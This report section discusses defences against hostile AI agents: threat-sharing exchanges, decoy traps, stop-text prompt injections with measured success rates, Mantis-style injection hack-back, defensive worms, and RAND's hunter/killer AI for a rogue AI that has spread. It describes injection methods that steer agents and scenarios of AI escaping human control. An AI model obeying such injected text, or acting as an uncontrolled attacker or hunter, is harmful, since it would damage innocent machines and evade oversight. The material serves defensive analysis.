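The evidence about an agent may include private conversations and the model's written reasoning. Companies that share this evidence could reduce the risk to privacy with secure multi-party computation, a method that lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could find the targets that appear in suspicious sessions at both companies while keeping their other targets secret. They would still have to decide which sessions are suspicious, and a match might only mean that two security researchers were studying the same website.

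Competition law is another obstacle, since competitors would use an exchange to discuss their customers. If all the large AI companies closed a customer's accounts because of one mistaken report, the customer might not find another provider. An exchange could therefore share evidence and let each company decide what to do. That would protect customers better than a shared blacklist, but it would slow the response to a real attack.

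Attackers can poison shared warnings by sending false reports or by fooling honest reporters. The attackers who used honeypots to get legitimate security companies blocked were fooling honest reporters. Costa and colleagues describe a similar weakness in older systems that blocked any address seen scanning a network. An attacker could send scanning traffic with a forged sender address, and the system would block its innocent owner.

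This trick doesn't work for an ordinary web visit, because the server's replies would go to the address's innocent owner. However, many people can share one real address, such as the customers of a company that runs AI agents on rented machines. If one customer's agent attacks a shop and thousands of shops block the address, they also block the company's other customers.

Vigilante's rules would help protect an exchange from false reports. Vigilante's machines forward only alerts that they have tested, ignore repeats, and limit how many alerts they will test from each neighbour. An exchange for agents would also need a rule for weaker evidence, since members can't test most claims about conduct. A company that confirms that a honeytoken was stolen could lock the affected account at once. An unconfirmed report about an address should only lead a site to keep better logs or add a check before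 a payment, and it should expire quickly.

Alerts may also contain text that an attacking agent wrote. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that an exchange will need AI to analyse its data, so an attacker could hide a prompt injection in that text. Putting times, addresses and model versions in fixed fields would limit this risk, because ordinary software can check them without a language model.

Small sites would probably benefit least from shared warnings. The Global Signal Exchange charges most of its members, and even free threat data takes expertise to use. Public alerts would remove the fee, but a volunteer who runs an old wiki is unlikely to read them, so hosting companies and the makers of website software would have to apply them for the volunteer. In Vigilante, well-connected machines similarly test alerts and pass them to ordinary ones.

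### What existed by late 2026

The best-known new exchange in the United States, Gold Eagle, handles flaws in software rather than the conduct of agents. The White House announced this cybersecurity clearinghouse in July 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). It collects and checks reports of flaws that AI has discovered, and helps distribute the patches (Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes the process). It resembles Vigilante in that others can test whether a reported flaw is real. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts called the government's promises about it overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

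A US centre for sharing information about AI security would be closer to an ACE. The White House ordered one in 2025, but in February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). CISA (2025) had already published a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI incidents.

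The government was also working on something like the alert standard. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the president's advisers met on 12 November and discussed progress on national standards that would cover how AI developers disclose safety incidents and exchange security information. Developers had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

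Government agencies issue public warnings about particular attack tools. The FBI published one about ARTEX on 13 November, and CISA followed on 1 December with a bulletin on ARTEX and several similar tools. Attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, so the FBI's warning came ten weeks or more after they started. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) and OpenAI announced a pilot to help state and local governments use AI in their defences.

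Much of this sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law lapsed during a government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). Industry groups say that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections. Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend it to 2035 and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time, but the Senate has not passed its own version (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

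Even a permanent extension would leave a gap for counter-agents, because the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a website's consumer terms of service. The act would protect companies that shared reports of an AI attack agent stealing passwords, but it might not protect them if they shared reports of a shopping assistant that had only ignored a shop's rules.

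## Software that fights back instead of warning

A warning leaves it to someone else to stop the agent, but some defensive software responds to the agent directly. The mildest kind only changes what a suspicious visitor finds on the defender's own site. More aggressive kinds interfere with the visiting agent, take over the machine it runs on, or spread to computers whose owners have no connection to the defender. Security specialists use the term "hack-back" for a victim entering or damaging an attacker's systems in response to an attack.

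### Mazes and copies on the defender's own site

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a free option that lets customers send unwelcome crawlers into a maze of pages. When Cloudflare detects a crawler ignoring a site owner's wishes, it adds hidden links to the site. These lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance, which contain accurate science, to avoid spreading misinformation, but are unrelated to the site. The crawler wastes time and computing power on them, and because it isn't blocked, its operator gets no hint that it has been detected.

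The maze also helps detect bots. Cloudflare reasons that no person would follow four links into it, so the company records the traits of any visitor that does and uses them to recognise bots on other customers' sites. The option was still available in August 2026, according to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation. The announcement doesn't include an estimate of the resources crawlers waste in the maze. It should work best on bots that copy everything they can reach, because an AI agent with a specific task, such as booking a table, has no reason to go in.

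In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) built a trap for more dangerous visitors. Before an attack, a language model reads a web application's code and plans decoys, such as fake pages and fake passwords. A router, ordinary software with fixed rules, then monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a fake password or opens a decoy page, the router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the site that contains no real secrets.

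The researchers tested the trap on 40 web applications with known critical flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the attacker, broke into 26 of them without the trap and 5 with it. ARTEX, the attack tool that the FBI warned about in November, broke into 20 without the trap and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 runs against the trap were valid. The team had designed the trap around Opus 4.8 and these 40 applications, so a further test on 20 new applications is more convincing. ARTEX broke into 15 of those without the trap and none with it.

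ARTEX broke in during about half of its runs against the trap, but it only reached the copy. The defence therefore doesn't depend on fixing the flaw first, which is useful when attackers work faster than administrators can install patches. ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, so a real operator would have received false information. Planning the decoys typically cost about $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

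The trap can't undo anything a visitor does before the router identifies it. The experiment gave each attacker its own connection, so the router could always group its requests. On the public internet, an attacker that changed its identity would start again as a new visitor. If the router sent a customer to the copy by mistake, the customer might place an order that the shop never received. But the damage would stay on the defender's own site, where the owner could find and correct it.

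### Text that makes an agent stop

A site can also display text meant to make a visiting agent give up its task. The text stays on the defender's page but affects software that belongs to someone else.

Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested four such texts on agents doing harmful jobs, such as collecting personal data or scanning a shop for security holes. The first was a command to stop, written by a person, and the second was a legal notice citing real computer crime laws. The third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised against a single model. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that would lead a model to conclude for itself that its task was illegitimate.

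The researchers also gave agents 250 harmless tasks on pages containing the same texts. The table shows the results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Harmful runs it stopped | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Command to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |

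AutoGuard offers the best compromise, but it is still a poor one. If 100 agents visited a site and five were hostile, AutoGuard would, at these rates, stop two or three of the hostile agents and disrupt the tasks of about 54 of the 95 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment settings. That would spare agents that are just browsing, but customers' assistants also have good reasons to visit payment pages.

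The results also depend on the model. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task on its own, AutoGuard stopped 98% of runs by one agent based on Grok-4.3. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Google's Gemma 4. When the attacker's instructions told the agent to ignore such text, AutoGuard's average fell to 16%. The experiment also made sure that every agent read the text, which a real site can't do. Stop-text is therefore most likely to work on agents whose operators haven't prepared for it, and many of those agents are legitimate.

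The legal notice lets an owner who wants no agents at all say so openly. If a visitor ignores the notice, a counter-agent can cite it when reporting that visitor.

### Traps that reach the attacker's machine

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system built to disrupt AI attackers that can act on either side of the legal boundary. Mantis places easily exploited decoys beside the real services on a server. Once an agent has broken into a decoy, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the decoy's reply. Waiting for the break-in gives the defender good evidence of hostile intent, and the researchers found that agents were easier to steer after apparent progress in the attack.

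In its passive mode, Mantis leads the agent into a tarpit, a trap that runs entirely on the defender's server and keeps the agent searching an endless tree of fake folders for a file that doesn't exist. Mantis can list thousands of folders at each level, which raises the attacker's bill because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes. In its active mode, Mantis hacks back by tricking the agent into running a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent is using.

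The researchers tested three attack agents running on 2024 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents broke into the practice machines in 134 of 150 attempts without Mantis, and in less than 3% of attempts with it. Mantis achieved its own goal in about 95% of the defended runs. The practice machines were very easy to break into, which made the test harder for the defence because an agent could succeed quickly without touching a decoy.

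The same tricks may not work on newer models, since AI companies train them to resist injected text. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust models remain vulnerable when a group of AI agents searches for an injection that works. A defender could probably keep Mantis effective, but would have to keep updating it.

A more basic problem with the active mode is that a careful attacker runs the agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, so taking over that machine achieves little. The mode would most affect careless attackers and people whose computers an attacker has hijacked. *Say Shibboleth*, which two of Mantis's three creators later co-wrote, says such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back. Even the tarpit can hurt an outsider, since the account's owner pays for the wasted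 text if the attacker is using stolen access to an AI service.

### Programs that spread to other people's computers

The Welchia worm of 2003 is the classic example of a defensive program that spread without permission. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a worm that had appeared about a week earlier. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its search for more machines to enter then produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including some that Blaster had barely affected.

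Welchia's author may have meant well, and did program the worm to delete itself in 2004, but administrators still had to remove it as a second infection. Once it was loose, nobody could slow it down when the networks began to fail. It also had no way to detect whether a computer was in the middle of important work before restarting it.

Stacey and Bar-Yam nevertheless argued for self-propagating security software in *Principles of Security* (2013), which they had written in 2008 as a report for a US Navy study group. They pointed out that malicious programs can copy themselves across the internet, while defences reach only the machines whose owners install them. Attackers can therefore take over the weakest computers and use them against the rest. When the human immune system learns to recognise a threat, it spreads that response throughout the body rather than leaving each cell to defend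 itself. Stacey and Bar-Yam wanted "non-destructive" programs to spread defences across the internet in the same way, and routers to help filter traffic.

They acknowledged that an immune system needs careful regulation to avoid harming the body it protects. The comparison is weaker on consent. All the cells in a body depend on its survival, but computers on the internet belong to millions of people who may reasonably disagree about what should run on them.

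In 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, made a new case for the idea by proposing "antibotty" networks that would inoculate devices nobody can update. The proposal grew out of *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which treats the internet as a critical system that developed without such defences.

The case for fighting back is strong when the device is an old camera or router whose maker has gone out of business. No patch exists, so a warning gives the owner nothing to install, and the owner may not even know the device is online. Even when owners could fix their devices, emails about Mirai infections had no observable effect. Meanwhile, attackers keep scanning for vulnerable devices and will probably take this one over, and they may then use it to attack a hospital or a bank. A defensive program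 could close the one dangerous hole first. Its designers could learn from Welchia by making it spread slowly and limiting its traffic, and AI might write a fix for each type of device whose maker offers none.

This answers the complaint about overloaded networks, but a fix can still break a device. If a program inoculated 10 million devices and damaged only one in a thousand, it would break 10,000, and some of those might control medical equipment or a factory. Nobody can test a fix on every unusual set-up. Attackers would also want to take over a network that can enter any neglected device.

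Less intrusive methods can often give the same protection. An internet provider can filter dangerous traffic to a device without changing anything on it, or quarantine its connection. Quarantine worked far better than email against Mirai. Vigilante also spread its defence against worms quickly, and only to machines whose owners had joined. The best case for antibotty networks is therefore limited to dangerous devices that neither the owner nor the provider will deal with.

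### Hunting an AI that has spread around the world

All these methods assume that somebody still controls most of the internet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, instead considers an AI outside human control that has spread, or is about to spread, across the world's computers and is an imminent threat to human life and the US government. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Two of them are shutting down the internet and detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics. The others use AI against the rogue AI.

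"Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would deprive the rogue AI of computing power by copying themselves onto the machines it uses and running useless calculations there. They would need to break into computers, keep running there, and rewrite themselves quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

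"Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Like the vermin, it would need advanced hacking skills, which Vermeer thinks would exist by then because the rogue AI would have them too. Vermeer doubts that it could defeat an adaptive opponent while staying under human control, since the restrictions needed to control it could make it too slow or predictable to win. Its advantage would be computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to gather resources from scattered machines.

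Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but still calls them highly speculative. The vermin might lose to a more capable AI, and a hunter that escaped control would be a second rogue AI. He concludes that countries should plan a joint response in advance and put most effort into preventing such a crisis. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is more optimistic about defensive AI and calls for research into capabilities that could weaken a rogue military agent. It also recommends backup systems that don't depend on computers. Vermeer wants more research too, so the main difference between the papers is that he expects less from it.

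His doubts apply to an extreme emergency and don't settle what a counter-agent should do about an intruder on an ordinary website. But if the risks of such tools are barely acceptable when humanity is in danger, they are hard to justify for everyday uses such as protecting a shop.

### The case for stopping at a warning

The argument against letting a counter-agent attack has four premises:

1. The defender usually can't be sure who is behind an agent.
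2. The attacking machine may belong to another victim.
3. The law forbids unauthorised access, even in defence.
4. Software that attacks on its own could choose the wrong target or get out of control.

If these are true, a counter-agent should protect its own side and warn someone who has the authority to do more.

Uncertain attribution is a serious problem even for governments. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acted as the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack that nobody could at first attribute. About a week later, in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Attribution emerged as a key need because it shaped how countries could respond. Defenders can block a machine's connection without knowing who controls the machine. Supporters of hack-back could say the same about breaking into it, but this is less true because the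 defender needs to know what else the machine does and whom the interruption would hurt.

There is good evidence that an attacking machine may belong to a victim. *self hosting self defense*, a talk about running a small website, described a flood of thousands of bot requests a minute. The addresses the presenter sampled all belonged to ordinary home connections around the world. Attackers also hijack other people's servers to run AI models. Some criminals rent their machines instead, but the defender often can't tell the difference from outside, so almost every counterattack risks harming an innocent owner.

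The main US law against hacking has no general exception for victims who strike back, as IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) explains. But on 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to let approved companies spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hacking groups, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026). News coverage soon called the companies "cyber privateers", Hardy notes in *Missed the Marque* (2026).

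The change is narrower than the label suggests. The government selects the targets, and each company must pass vetting, sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and set aside $1 million in case it breaks its obligations. Texas Public Radio's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) reports that the memorandum doesn't change the hacking laws. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) describes the legal questions for participants as novel. Former homeland security official Paul Rosenzweig told NPR that operations abroad would almost certainly break the laws of the countries where they took place, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026).

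So a website owner whose counter-agent broke into an attacker's machine would still probably be committing a crime. But the law has begun to loosen, so the case against counterattacks can't depend on it alone. The practical risks remain even when a company has permission. The security executive Chris Wysopal told NPR that a company could take down a hospital's servers by mistake.

Software that fights back is dangerous partly because of false alarms. Where rogue agents are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alerts. These mistakes waste people's time if the detector only sends warnings, but a detector that attacks whatever it flags could damage hundreds of harmless machines before anyone notices. If the counter-agent uses a language model, an attacker could also use prompt injection to make it attack a target of their choosing.

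Requiring a person to approve each attack would reduce this risk but remove most of the speed that makes automatic attacks attractive. Fixed rules are safer than a language model that chooses its own methods. Roh and colleagues' router, for example, can act at once because the worst it can do is send a visitor to the wrong copy of a site.

### When warnings are too slow

The best argument for fighting back is that warnings often come too late. An attack may take only hours, while most recipients in the notification experiments did nothing for weeks.

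A defender can act quickly without entering the attacker's machine. The owner of the attacked site can let software block a session, cancel a stolen password or divert an intruder to a copy of the site within seconds. Cloud companies and AI developers can also stop agents on systems they control. Because speed matters, there is good reason to automate these steps and have contacts ready before an attack.

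If a machine is attacking a hospital, its owner doesn't respond, and its hosting company refuses to help or can't be found, a hack-back might do less harm than waiting. The four premises make hack-back a bad general policy, but it doesn't follow that it would be wrong in every emergency. They suggest that someone other than the victim's software should make the decision.

### Clean-ups with a court's permission

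A court can sometimes authorise a clean-up on machines whose owners haven't acted. In early 2021 attackers broke into many organisations' email servers through flaws in Microsoft Exchange and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Microsoft and the US government publicised the problem, and owners removed the shells from thousands of machines, but hundreds remained. In April the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to enter the remaining servers in the United States, copy the web shells as evidence and delete them.

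The FBI did roughly what Welchia had done, but with limits that a worm lacks. A judge reviewed the plan, and the FBI removed only web shells it had already identified and tried to notify the owners. It didn't install Microsoft's patch or search for other malicious programs. That caution lowered the risk of breaking something, but a cleaned server could still be vulnerable, so owners still needed the warning.

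Companies can also go to court. Microsoft used civil lawsuits to help dismantle Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, in 2011. Its action against another network, Citadel, drew criticism in 2013 for harming innocent third parties, according to IR Global. Judges rely on evidence that usually comes from only one side, so a court order can still lead to mistakes, though it makes someone answerable for them.

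Courts are also slower than AI agents. The Exchange clean-up came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. An American court also has limited authority over machines in other countries. Judges could prepare for faster cases by agreeing in advance on what evidence they need and which actions are narrow enough to approve within hours. A counter-agent could help by preserving logs, listing the affected machines and recording which owners were warned but didn't act. Investigators could then ask a judge for permission to remove one identified program from those machines only.
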